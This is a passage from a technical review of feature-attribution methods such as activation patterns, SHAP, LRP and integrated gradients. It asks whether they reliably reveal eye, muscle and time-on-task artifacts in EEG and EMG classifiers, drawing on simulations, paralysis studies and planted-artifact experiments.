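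Haufe and colleagues respond with a transformation that turns a linear model's weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a single output $\hat{s}$, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and that output:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}[x, \hat{s}]$$

Here $w$ holds the weights and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. The weights combine the channels to extract a signal, and the pattern gives the strength of that signal in each channel. In the example with weights 1 and −1, the output is $s$, which covaries with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$, so the pattern is (1, 0). For the jaw-tension classifier, the pattern would be nonzero at the temple and zero at the parietal electrode, exposing the artifact.

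In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, 64 channels recorded a mixture of a weak signal, a strong disturbance and noise. The weights of three classifiers had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the signal's true layout, while the patterns had correlations of 0.96 or more. Most of the classifiers also put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained no signal. Those weights were stable across simulated datasets and would have been statistically significant, so a researcher could get the same map repeatedly and still wrongly conclude that the corner contained signal.

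They also extracted five alpha rhythms from a real EEG recording of a man resting with his eyes closed. For each rhythm, a single source in the brain explained the pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but fitted the corresponding weights poorly (0.27 to 0.56). Two of the sources lay near the motor cortex and three at the back of the head, where vision is processed. All five sets of weights were largest over the centre of the head, so someone who mistook them for a map of the brain would have placed visual rhythms near the motor cortex, where researchers studying hand movements would look for a signal.

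The transformation is now routine in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which decodes magnetic recordings of brain activity, applies it using a standard software package.

However, an activation pattern doesn't show which channels the model uses. The frown detector ignores theta power, but theta rises and falls with the frown and therefore with the output, so the pattern marks theta as strongly as muscle activity. Activation patterns solve the suppressor problem but fail on correlated features like these, which interventional SHAP handles correctly. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't separate correlated processes, but they don't consider this a flaw because the marked channels are related to the process under study. That defence is fair if the aim is to learn about the brain, but it doesn't help someone who wants to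 know which of two correlated features a classifier depends on.

It is unclear how often suppressors distort published maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but warns that the size of the effect in practice may vary widely between fields. The effect is likely in EEG, because every electrode records a mixture of sources and subtracting one electrode from another is an effective way to separate them.

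### Scrambled networks

Another way to test an attribution method is to destroy what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and computed the attributions again. A map that reflects what a network learned should change a great deal, but the maps from some methods hardly changed.

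Later work supports the concern for part of the LRP family. Wilming and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Sixt and colleagues of convergence problems in LRP and related methods. As these methods pass relevance back through many layers, they can converge on nearly the same map whatever the last layers contain, even though those layers produce the classifier's final output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add that attribution maps for images often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

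An equivalent for EEG would be a map that follows whatever is strongest in the recording. Since the basic LRP rule depends on activations as well as weights, large voltages tend to attract relevance even when the weights are random. Alpha is the strongest brain rhythm in EEG, so a map that highlights it may reflect the recording more than the network. A quick way to check is to compute the same map for a network with randomized weights. Boosted trees have no such weights, but researchers can retrain them on shuffled labels instead.

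An attribution map that changes little when the weights are scrambled isn't necessarily worthless, because any method that multiplies by the input should produce somewhat similar maps when the input stays the same. Passing the test also proves little. In the suppressor example, replacing the weights 1 and −1 with random numbers changes the gradient completely, so the gradient method passes. Yet for the original classifier, it still gives full weight to a channel that has nothing to do with the signal.

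### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

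The theorem concerns local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one feature of one recording changes by a limited amount. Suppose a classifier uses only theta power and outputs 0.1 for the half of the dataset with low theta and 0.9 for the rest, so its average output is 0.5. For a recording with very high theta, completeness requires a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, although moderate changes in theta would leave the output at 0.9. A second classifier with the same average might output 0.5 for this recording, with its output rising steeply as theta increases around that point. The score is then 0, although even a slight change in theta would change the output.

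Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible under two further conditions. The comparison data must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models must be rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, as moderately sized neural networks are. Then for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. If a researcher uses the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, the chance of detecting a sensitive model and the chance of clearing an insensitive one, each taken for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Boosted trees fall outside the theorem as stated because their outputs change in steps, but the first classifier above also has stepped outputs and shows the same behaviour.

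One good defense of SHAP is that the theorem is about the worst case, and trained models may behave much better than the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, so they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they checked whether they could use the attributions to predict how changing a feature would affect the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked well on the images.

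The other reply is that SHAP was never meant to describe local behaviour. It compares a recording with the average of the dataset, and for the first classifier a score of 0.4 correctly reflects that low theta would have produced a lower output. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to give credit in this situation, where the function has gone flat. To find out whether a classifier exploits frowning, arguably we should compare frowning with not frowning, which need not be a small change. This reply has some force, but the experiments weaken it, because Bilodeau and colleagues got similar results when they varied the size of the change from 1% to 50% of a feature's range, and half the range is no longer very local.

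Given the theorem, a high SHAP value may still be meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee what would happen if the feature changed unless more is known about the model. If the model is known to be linear, for example, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly.

### What would make an explanation correct?

Many of these disputes continue because few methods come with a definition of the right answer. Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (revised April 2026) that most methods are defined only by their own algorithm, so nobody can say when the result is wrong. They propose that researchers first state what a user needs to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method and test it on data where the answer is known.

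Their main example of a requirement is the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a nonzero score is statistically associated with the label. Activation patterns have it, unlike the methods in the suppressor example. PatternGAM and PatternLocal, two recent extensions of activation patterns to nonlinear models, also have it under stated conditions.

Haufe and colleagues also criticise the most common way to measure faithfulness, which is to remove a feature and check whether accuracy drops. In the suppressor example, removing $x_2$ leaves only the noisy first channel, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 69%. A method that scores $x_2$ highly would therefore look faithful. I don't consider this a failure of the measure, since the classifier did depend on $x_2$, but the drop can't show that $x_2$ carries information about the label.

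The statistical association property is of limited use in detecting artifacts. An artifact predicts the label by definition, so a method with this property may give it any score. In the frown example, theta power also predicts the label, so the method may credit it even though the classifier ignores it. The property screens out suppressors, which would have helped with the jaw-tension classifier, but it doesn't distinguish artifacts from genuine signal. Haufe and colleagues present it as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

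They also point out that users need different information. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know everything the model depends on, including suppressors. A physician who wants to be sure that a model relies only on biologically relevant features needs to know how each feature came to be related to the diagnosis, which is a fact about the data and the world. No existing method provides both kinds of information.

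Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a model predicts perfectly and its explanation is perfectly faithful, one can't conclude that the model reaches its answers through the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves the mechanism of the phenomenon, so evidence about that has to come from elsewhere. For physiological classifiers, even fully establishing the first premise would therefore not establish the others.

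### Checking faithfulness for one model

Much of the evidence above concerns what a method can't guarantee for every model. A researcher with one trained classifier has an easier task, because they can experiment on it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that changing a feature directly and watching the output will reveal whether the model is sensitive to that feature, given enough tries and a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example of ten pixels where a watermark might appear, about 20,000 runs detect at least 90% of sensitive models and raise no false alarms. They also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Schirrmeister and colleagues made one kind of map in this way.

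For the driving classifier, trying 20 values of each of the 250 features on all 3,577 test samples would take about 18 million runs, which is manageable for boosted trees. The results would show which single features can change the output and in which direction, and Askari and colleagues could compare them with their SHAP ranking. Changing one feature at a time can miss redundant features, and the number of runs needed to test combinations grows exponentially with the number of features in each combination.

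Attributions can also help researchers choose what to test in such experiments. Oh and Jin recount a study of chest X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped these markers between images of infected and uninfected people, the classifier's outputs changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The attributions were faithful in that case, and they revealed an artifact. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found attributions much less useful when the artifact was not visible or the researcher did not already suspect it.

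These checks matter more when a model's developers have an interest in how it looks, because models can be trained to show innocuous attributions. For an honestly built classifier, defenders of attribution methods can reasonably argue that faithfulness should be measured, and that if a method predicts the effects of real changes to the input, it deserves some trust for that model and those inputs.

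## Can a feature that looks physiological carry an artifact?

Suppose a workload classifier passes these checks, and changing frontal theta power changes its output as its attributions predict. The argument from plausible attributions still depends on its third premise, that frontal theta power reflects only the process of interest. But measured theta power includes fluctuations in that band from every source, inside or outside the brain.

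### Eye activity in the theta band

*Ear-EEG sensitivity modeling for neural sources and ocular artifacts* explains that during a blink, the inner surface of the eyelid slides over the positively charged cornea and lets current flow. This produces a short pulse at the front of the head. In *Blink-Related Oscillations Provide Naturalistic Assessments of Brain Function and Cognitive Workload*, these pulses exceeded 250 microvolts before cleaning.

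A blink is a single pulse rather than a rhythm, but a band power calculation describes any trace as a sum of oscillations, and some of those that make up a blink are in the theta band. A triangular pulse 250 microvolts high and 0.3 seconds long has only about 1.5% of its energy between 4 and 8 Hz. In a two-second sample, that still adds as much theta power as a continuous theta rhythm with an amplitude of nearly 10 microvolts. *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity* gives the range of eye artifacts as 3 to 15 Hz, which covers all of theta and alpha.

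Blinks are a problem because people blink less when they are busy, so blink rate predicts the workload label. In the blink study, the average rate fell from 19.4 blinks a minute at low workload to 16.0 at medium and 11.9 at high. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of research using a multitasking test, reports the same trend for visually demanding tasks. The EEG cap also records blinks clearly enough for researchers to count them. *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation* took its blink counts from a frontal electrode and computed its workload index from frontal theta and parietal alpha.

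The textbook pattern is more theta power at high workload, but fewer blinks mean less theta power. A classifier that exploited a drop in blinking at high workload would therefore treat low frontal theta as a sign of high workload. A ranking by absolute SHAP values would place frontal theta near the top without showing the direction of its effect. Plotting the SHAP values against theta power would reveal the reversal.

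Eye movements can raise theta power, as mental effort does, and then the plot wouldn't help distinguish the two. When someone glances to the side, the voltage shifts and stays shifted until the eyes move again. Over a series of glances, the voltage trace looks like an irregular staircase, and its edges add power at low frequencies, including theta. If the harder task has a busier display, people will probably look around more and theta power will rise.

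Researchers usually remove eye activity with independent component analysis, as Askari and colleagues did. In the blink study, this cleaning removed the visible pulses and reduced an index of eye contamination from 6.07 to 2.18 on average. Clean EEG may also score above zero, so the remaining eye activity is hard to estimate. Even a small residue may be enough for a classifier to exploit if it differs consistently between conditions.

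### Muscle activity across the scalp

Muscle activity is strongest at high frequencies. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* puts the peak at 30 to 40 Hz for the muscle that wrinkles the brow and at 50 to 60 Hz for one of the chewing muscles. But muscle activity also extends far below its peak, so theta and alpha may contain it too.

In *EMG contamination of EEG*, Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003) asked 25 healthy adults to raise their eyebrows or clench their jaws. At 15% of maximum effort, muscle activity was detectable near the top of the head, well away from either muscle. On average it appeared there above 12 Hz, and in some people above 8 Hz, a range that includes the whole alpha band.

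Clenching the jaw also raised power at C3 and C4, the usual electrodes for studying hand movement. At the sides of the head it increased the alpha peak, which Goncharova and colleagues took as a sign that jaw muscle activity has a component in the alpha range. Many people had sharp muscle peaks in the beta band that looked like brain rhythms. An expert therefore can't rule out muscle activity just because a feature is in a low band, comes from a central electrode or has a narrow peak.

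The most direct way to measure the muscle contribution to scalp recordings is to paralyse the muscles. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia put volunteers on a ventilator and gave them a drug that paralyses the muscles for about an hour but leaves the person awake. Above 20 Hz, scalp recordings had 10 to 200 times as much power without paralysis as with it. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review from 2026, still gives this range for the ratio of muscle to brain activity between 20 and 100 Hz, and notes that muscle contamination is worst at the sides of the head. At these ratios, the brain supplies between 0.5% and roughly 10% of the measured power.

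Few people have undergone this procedure. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* reports that the group's papers over 13 years used the same volunteers, two at first and eventually six. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but a tenfold difference is too large for chance variation between recordings to explain.

*Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) compared four paralysed volunteers with 98 unparalysed people during mental tasks. In the unparalysed group, fast scalp activity increased during the tasks. The increase didn't depend on a task's difficulty, but was larger when the task involved moving the limbs or eyes. In the paralysed volunteers, mental tasks produced no significant change in average gamma power.

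This is mildly reassuring for a workload experiment whose easy and hard versions require the same movements, but worrying for classifying driving manoeuvres, which involve different arm, leg and eye movements. Askari and colleagues filtered their EEG to 0.5–40 Hz, which keeps the 20–40 Hz range. That range covers more than half of their beta band and whatever the filter left of their gamma band.

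### A measure of consciousness that followed the muscles

*An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) used the Flinders recordings to show how much a respected physiological feature can mislead. Anaesthetists want to detect patients who wake up during surgery but can't move because of muscle-blocking drugs. Researchers have proposed many EEG measures of consciousness for this purpose. They usually validate them by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or anaesthetised, but the two groups also differ in muscle tone.

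Halder and colleagues used recordings of six volunteers in three states: awake with working muscles, awake but paralysed, and sedated and paralysed. They trained classifiers to separate the first state from the last, using one measure at a time, and tested each classifier on a volunteer it had not been trained on. Several measures separated the two states almost perfectly, including gamma power and Lempel–Ziv complexity, which rises as a signal becomes harder to compress and has a theoretical link to consciousness.

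They then gave the classifiers the recordings of people who were awake but paralysed:

| Measure | Segments from awake, paralysed people correctly labelled "aware" |
| --- | --- |
| Alpha power | 93% |
| Gamma power | 1% |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 0% |

A classifier that receives only complexity can't rely on anything else, so attributing its decisions to complexity is faithful. Experts would also have found complexity plausible. Average complexity fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when the muscles stopped working, and only a little further, to 0.55, under sedation. The largest drops were at electrodes near major muscles, as one would expect if muscle activity had made the signal complex.

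The numbers are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for alpha power runs from 44% to 97%. Halder and colleagues also couldn't verify that the sedated volunteers were unaware, although none remembered anything afterwards. That uncertainty matters little for the main result, because the people classified as unaware were awake.

Theta power over the front of the head also differed significantly between the two awake states. Muscle activity may have contributed to the difference, but the unusual experience of lying paralysed on a ventilator could itself change a brain rhythm. Alpha power did much better than complexity, so a feature that looks physiological doesn't necessarily fail. However, Halder and colleagues warn against generalising from alpha's success, because different anaesthetics affect alpha power differently.

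### Alpha power and time on task

Alpha has a different weakness, which involves no contamination from outside the brain. Benwell, London and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency and power of human alpha oscillations drift systematically with time-on-task*, analysed EEG from 34 people who did visual tasks for about an hour. They removed eye and muscle activity and looked at the second before each stimulus. Alpha power rose over the session, while alpha's peak frequency fell. *Spontaneous Oscillatory Activity in Episodic Timing* later found higher resting alpha power after a session than before it (21.6 against 18.7), but no significant change in frequency.

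Behaviour also drifts during a session, which can create a false link between EEG and behaviour. In *Characterising time-on-task effects on oscillatory and aperiodic EEG components*, Kopčanová, Thut and colleagues (2025) had 36 people judge 900 briefly shown characters as letters or numbers. Alpha power and frequency were related to response time on each trial, but people also responded faster as the session went on. When Kopčanová and colleagues added the trial's position in the session to their statistical model, this relationship with alpha disappeared. Relationships between EEG and people's confidence in their answers remained after the same correction.

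A fixed task order can cause this problem in a workload experiment. Alpha power tends to rise over a session, so if everyone does the hard task first and the easy task last, it will tend to be higher in the easy task. Physiologists expect the same pattern from workload, but here it would appear even if difficulty had no effect on alpha. Mixing easy and hard trials throughout the session would help, but cleaning the recordings wouldn't, because the alpha rhythm does come from the brain.

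In the driving study, if many participants did the separate drives in the same order, alpha power could help identify the manoeuvre because it would indicate how much of the session had passed. Askari and colleagues interpret the prominence of alpha and theta as evidence that the model "correctly identifies changes in cognitive state". Some of those changes may well be cognitive, since people become tired or bored over 90 minutes, but tiredness and boredom are different from the mental demand of braking.

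### Left-right differences

Asymmetry is an appealing physiological marker of one-sided movement because the expected direction is specific. But the eyes also produce strong asymmetries. At 5 to 20 microvolts per degree, a 20-degree glance to the side changes the voltage between the two sides of the eyes by 100 to 400 microvolts. *Combining EEG and eye tracking* found that the shift grows roughly in proportion to the size of the eye movement, and that glances to the left and right produce equally regular patterns on the scalp. A classifier could easily use these patterns as a cue.

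The EEG from Alavi and colleagues' imagined-steering experiment probably contains this cue, as they acknowledge. The average responses at AF7 and AF8, two electrodes close to the eyes, changed polarity with the direction of the turn. The timing also fits gaze better than intention. Participants could see each bend a few seconds before they reached it, and a marker recorded when the bend began. The classifier used EEG from about 1.4 to 3.4 seconds after that marker, when the car on the screen was already turning. If it were detecting a decision to turn, the first two seconds after the marker should have been at least as useful, but they gave poor results. However, Alavi and colleagues had told participants to keep concentrating on the turn until it ended, so the classifier could instead have been detecting sustained mental effort.

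In a study on real roads, Alosaimi and colleagues found that most of their artifact-removal pipelines reduced the average F1 score (a measure that balances missed turns against false alarms) from 0.873 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Filtering alone lowered the score to 0.548, so a drop of this size can occur without any artifact being correctly identified. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the networks had relied on eye or muscle activity.

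A driver who turns right also looks right, moves both arms and may turn their head, all within a second or so. Signals from the eyes, neck muscles, arm muscles and motor cortex therefore differ between left and right turns, and each predicts the label.

The importance of EMG asymmetry in the driving study is easier to interpret, but it supports a smaller claim than it might seem to. Askari and colleagues treat each event marker as the start of the manoeuvre. If that is right, the last 1.5 seconds of each two-second "turn" sample fall within the turn, so the asymmetry may reflect the turn itself. They come close to saying this when they attribute the feature's importance to the "biomechanical reality" of steering.

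That is enough to detect manoeuvres, but in their introduction they argue for a more ambitious use. They say that steering and lane-position data mainly show the outcomes of a driver's mental processes, whereas physiological signals reach the processes that come first and allow early inference of intentions. But an arm that is already turning the wheel is also an outcome, and a sensor on the steering column could measure it more precisely. The case for intention would be stronger if the markers come well before the turn, as the dataset's description suggests, but even then the driver's grip could also explain the asymmetry.

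### An eye-movement artifact in a hand-movement classifier

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) presents a case in which attributions helped to expose an artifact of this kind. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. The study concerns LaBraM, a foundation model for EEG. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden parts of 2,500 hours of recordings. Other researchers can then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled recordings. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues explained the resulting classifiers with a version of LRP adapted to transformers, the type of network LaBraM uses.

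They first tested LRP on a task whose answer they knew, detecting heartbeats from EEG. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp and is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. They fine-tuned LaBraM for this task, and it reached 75% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two categories, so guessing scores 50%). In every run, LRP concentrated the relevance at Iz, the electrode nearest the heart in that cap. The sign of the relevance flipped between some runs, so they interpreted only its size. The check was useful but easy, because the signal has a single source in a known place.

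The heartbeat recordings came from people who watched virtual-reality scenes and continuously rated their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also trained models to predict these ratings, with a balanced accuracy of only about 55%. For arousal, the maps repeatedly highlighted electrodes over the brain areas that control movement. The models might have detected a bodily readiness that comes with arousal, or only the thumb movements. The maps for pleasantness lacked this pattern, although people rated it with the same thumb, and the researchers treat this as some evidence for readiness. That inference assumes people moved their thumbs in much the same way for both ratings. They present readiness as a hypothesis for future work, which seems right given the low accuracy.

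The main case uses a public dataset of hand movements. A target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the participant closed the fist on that side or imagined doing so. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used recordings from 106 people and kept a tenth of those people for testing. They fine-tuned LaBraM five times. Two runs exceeded 70% balanced accuracy on the test participants, and the other three stayed near chance. Nearly all the models they trained from scratch or only partly adapted also stayed near chance.

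In many of the unsuccessful runs, relevance was concentrated around the eyes. In the successful runs, the maps differed between left and right, as expected for a hand-movement task, but relevance was greatest at the outermost electrodes on the sides of the head. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues compared these positions with a published map of the motor cortex and found they were closer to the areas associated with eye movements than to those for the hands. The target appeared on the same side as the required movement, so participants had a reason to look that way. Someone who checked only for a left-right difference would have called the maps plausible, and the accuracy on new people did not reveal the problem either.

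It's less clear why the runs that focused on the eyes failed. If most people look towards the target, eye voltages should reveal the correct side in new people too. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suspect that these runs overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training recordings that didn't carry over. Those details might have been particular blinks rather than the direction of gaze.

To check that LRP was faithful, they took the best of the five runs and replaced ten channels one after another with an average value, starting with the most relevant. They measured how much this weakened the network's original decision:

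$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \operatorname{sign}(f(x)) \sum_{s=1}^{L} \bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(s)})\bigr] \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for a sample $x$. The output is positive for one hand and negative for the other. The sample after $s$ replacements is $x^{(s)}$, $L$ is 10, and the angle brackets mean an average over the 596 test samples. A higher score means that the network depended more on the channels identified by the ranking.

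| How they ranked the channels | Score |
| --- | --- |
| LRP, separately for each sample | 0.804 |
| LRP, one average map for all samples | 0.393 |
| Gradient times input, separately for each sample | 0.340 |
| Gradient times input, one average map | 0.096 |
| Random order | 0.052 |

LRP did far better than random order, which is good evidence that it was reasonably faithful for this network. But the average map scored less than half as much as the individual ones, and Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues looked for signs of an artifact in the average maps.

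They therefore also tested their suspicion by retraining. They picked out five suspected electrodes on the left side of the head (T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5) and the matching five on the right, then fine-tuned the model 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All 64 | 66.4% |
| Only the 10 suspected electrodes | 63.5% |
| All except those 10 | 58.4% |

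The median fell from 0.736 with all electrodes to 0.530 without the suspected ones (p = 0.028). Ten electrodes that few people would choose for detecting hand movements were thus almost as useful as the full cap. Accuracy varied widely between runs in all three conditions, probably because only some runs produced a strategy that worked on new people. Removing the suspected electrodes may have made such a strategy harder, but not impossible, to learn.

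The experiment supports the claim that the models relied on those ten electrodes, but it doesn't establish that they relied on eye movements. FC5 and C5 are close to C3, the standard electrode for the right hand, and every scalp electrode picks up activity from some distance away. The removed electrodes could have recorded both brain activity related to the hand movement and jaw muscle activity. The experiment also didn't test removing ten other electrodes for comparison.

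The electrodes directly around the eyes, such as AF7 and AF8, were not removed. If the models had needed only the voltage from the turning eyeballs, these electrodes could have supplied it, and removing the other ten should have reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the models used something recorded mainly at the sides of the head, perhaps the brain's control of eye movements, as Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues propose. C3 and C4 were also kept. If the models had been good at detecting the usual hand-movement rhythms, these two electrodes should have kept accuracy well above chance, but half of the runs without the suspected electrodes scored 53% or less.

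## What do attributions look like when an artifact has been planted?

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues had to work out afterwards what their hand-movement classifiers relied on, and couldn't fully determine it. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by planting an artifact in the training data and confirming that the model learned it. They can then test the fourth premise of the argument from plausible attributions, that a model relying on an artifact would have produced a different pattern of attributions.

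### Tags, stripes and blur

In the first experiment of this kind, published in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone age, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each task, they altered the training images of one category ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays) by pasting on a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes or blurring the background.

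A network trained on such images may still ignore the artifact, so they measured its reliance with what they call a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(\tilde{x}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artifact, $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the artifact added, $f$ gives the network's chosen category, and $j$ is the category that had the artifact in training. Suppose a network assigns 100 clean hand X-rays to categories other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9.

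Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the artifact, and those that scored below 0.1 for every artifact and category counted as normal. The experiment therefore compares networks that almost always follow the artifact with networks that almost never do. A classifier that got most of its accuracy from physiology and a little from an artifact would probably fall into neither group.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. They compared attribution maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything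 above 0.75 is high.

For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the average similarities were:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag-using network on tagged images, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
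| Tag-using and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag-using and normal networks, both on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row applies when a researcher already suspects the tag. All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but the second row shows that they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't use it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for normal networks (0.76) than for tag-using ones (0.71). A bright tag with sharp edges may get high scores whatever the network does with it, so a highlighted tag isn't enough to show that the network relies on it.

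The blurred background was much harder to detect. In the hand X-rays, maps from networks that used the blur had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal map, so even a researcher who suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it. Many EEG artifacts resemble the blur more than the tag because they don't occupy a separate part of the input. Muscle activity, for example, shares electrodes and frequency bands with brain rhythms. The comparison is only suggestive, since Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series.

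### Would a reader have noticed?

The last row of the table covers the case of a researcher who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues call this the cause-for-concern measure. They reason that if tag-using and normal networks have similar maps for these images, nothing will alert the researcher. They conclude that the methods fail to reveal unknown artifacts.

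Three of the four similarities don't fit this conclusion very well. They range from 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps of the two kinds of network differed considerably. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced maps that looked much the same. The pattern was similar for the knees (0.32 to 0.35, against 0.66 for guided backpropagation) and the dogs (0.39 to 0.42, against 0.64).

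But the difference is useful only to someone who has both maps. A researcher with one trained model doesn't know what a normal model's map would look like. Retraining on the same data wouldn't help, because the new model would probably learn the same tag. Training a normal model would require data without the tag, and a researcher who knew to remove the tag wouldn't need the map to find it.

It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to the tag, because two normal networks that start from different random weights will have somewhat different maps too. If the similarity between normal networks is also around 0.37, the tag made no detectable difference, whereas a similarity of 0.9 would mean it changed the maps a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, but their tables don't include this comparison.

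One could also defend the attribution methods by noting that these images contained no tag. A network that uses the tag has to base its output on something else when the tag is missing, perhaps the bones, and a faithful map would then highlight the bones. The map would be correct for that image, but it would be a mistake to assume that the network treats all images this way. Researchers who examine physiological recordings usually face a different problem, because the artifact is present but they don't recognise it.

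### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on an artifact.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly the output responds to a concept that the tester has named, or the training images that had most influenced the output. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The median ratings were:

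| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Artifact-using classifier, not warned | Artifact-using classifier, warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Of the explanations tested, only concept scores led people to reject the artifact-using classifiers, and only when people had been warned. To compute a concept score for an artifact, someone must first name the artifact and collect examples of it, so this success depended on someone already suspecting the artifact.

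The maps may still have had some effect. People who saw them without a warning gave the artifact-using classifiers a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from the control group, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. They gave the normal classifiers a 4, so they doubted the right models. But one-point differences are hard to interpret, because warned participants who saw no explanation rated the artifact-using classifiers higher (4) than the normal ones (3). A 3 is also the middle of the scale, so it would be a weak reason not to use a defective classifier.

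### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain evidence of an artifact that people can't see. They first tested the similarity measure itself, using invented maps for images of simple shapes. One set of maps was ideal, always highlighting the artifact when the network relied on it, and the other was pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it didn't separate a perfect method from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found that random images have a similarity near 0. The two groups probably scaled their maps differently, so labels such as "weak" and "high" may not mean the same thing in different experiments.

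Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and computed maps with integrated gradients. They then used maps from 70 networks of each kind to train another classifier, a "reader", to tell which kind of network had produced a map. They tested the reader on maps from the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

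| Images shown to the networks | Square in a corner | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat shapes, all images | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Flat shapes, only clean images from unaltered categories | 59% | 69% | 61% |
| 3D shapes, all images | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 3D shapes, only clean images from unaltered categories | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The most surprising rows are those for clean images, which had no artifact and belonged to categories that never had one in training. The reader could still identify the artifact-using networks almost perfectly for the 3D shapes, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the attribution maps for these images that a person could use.

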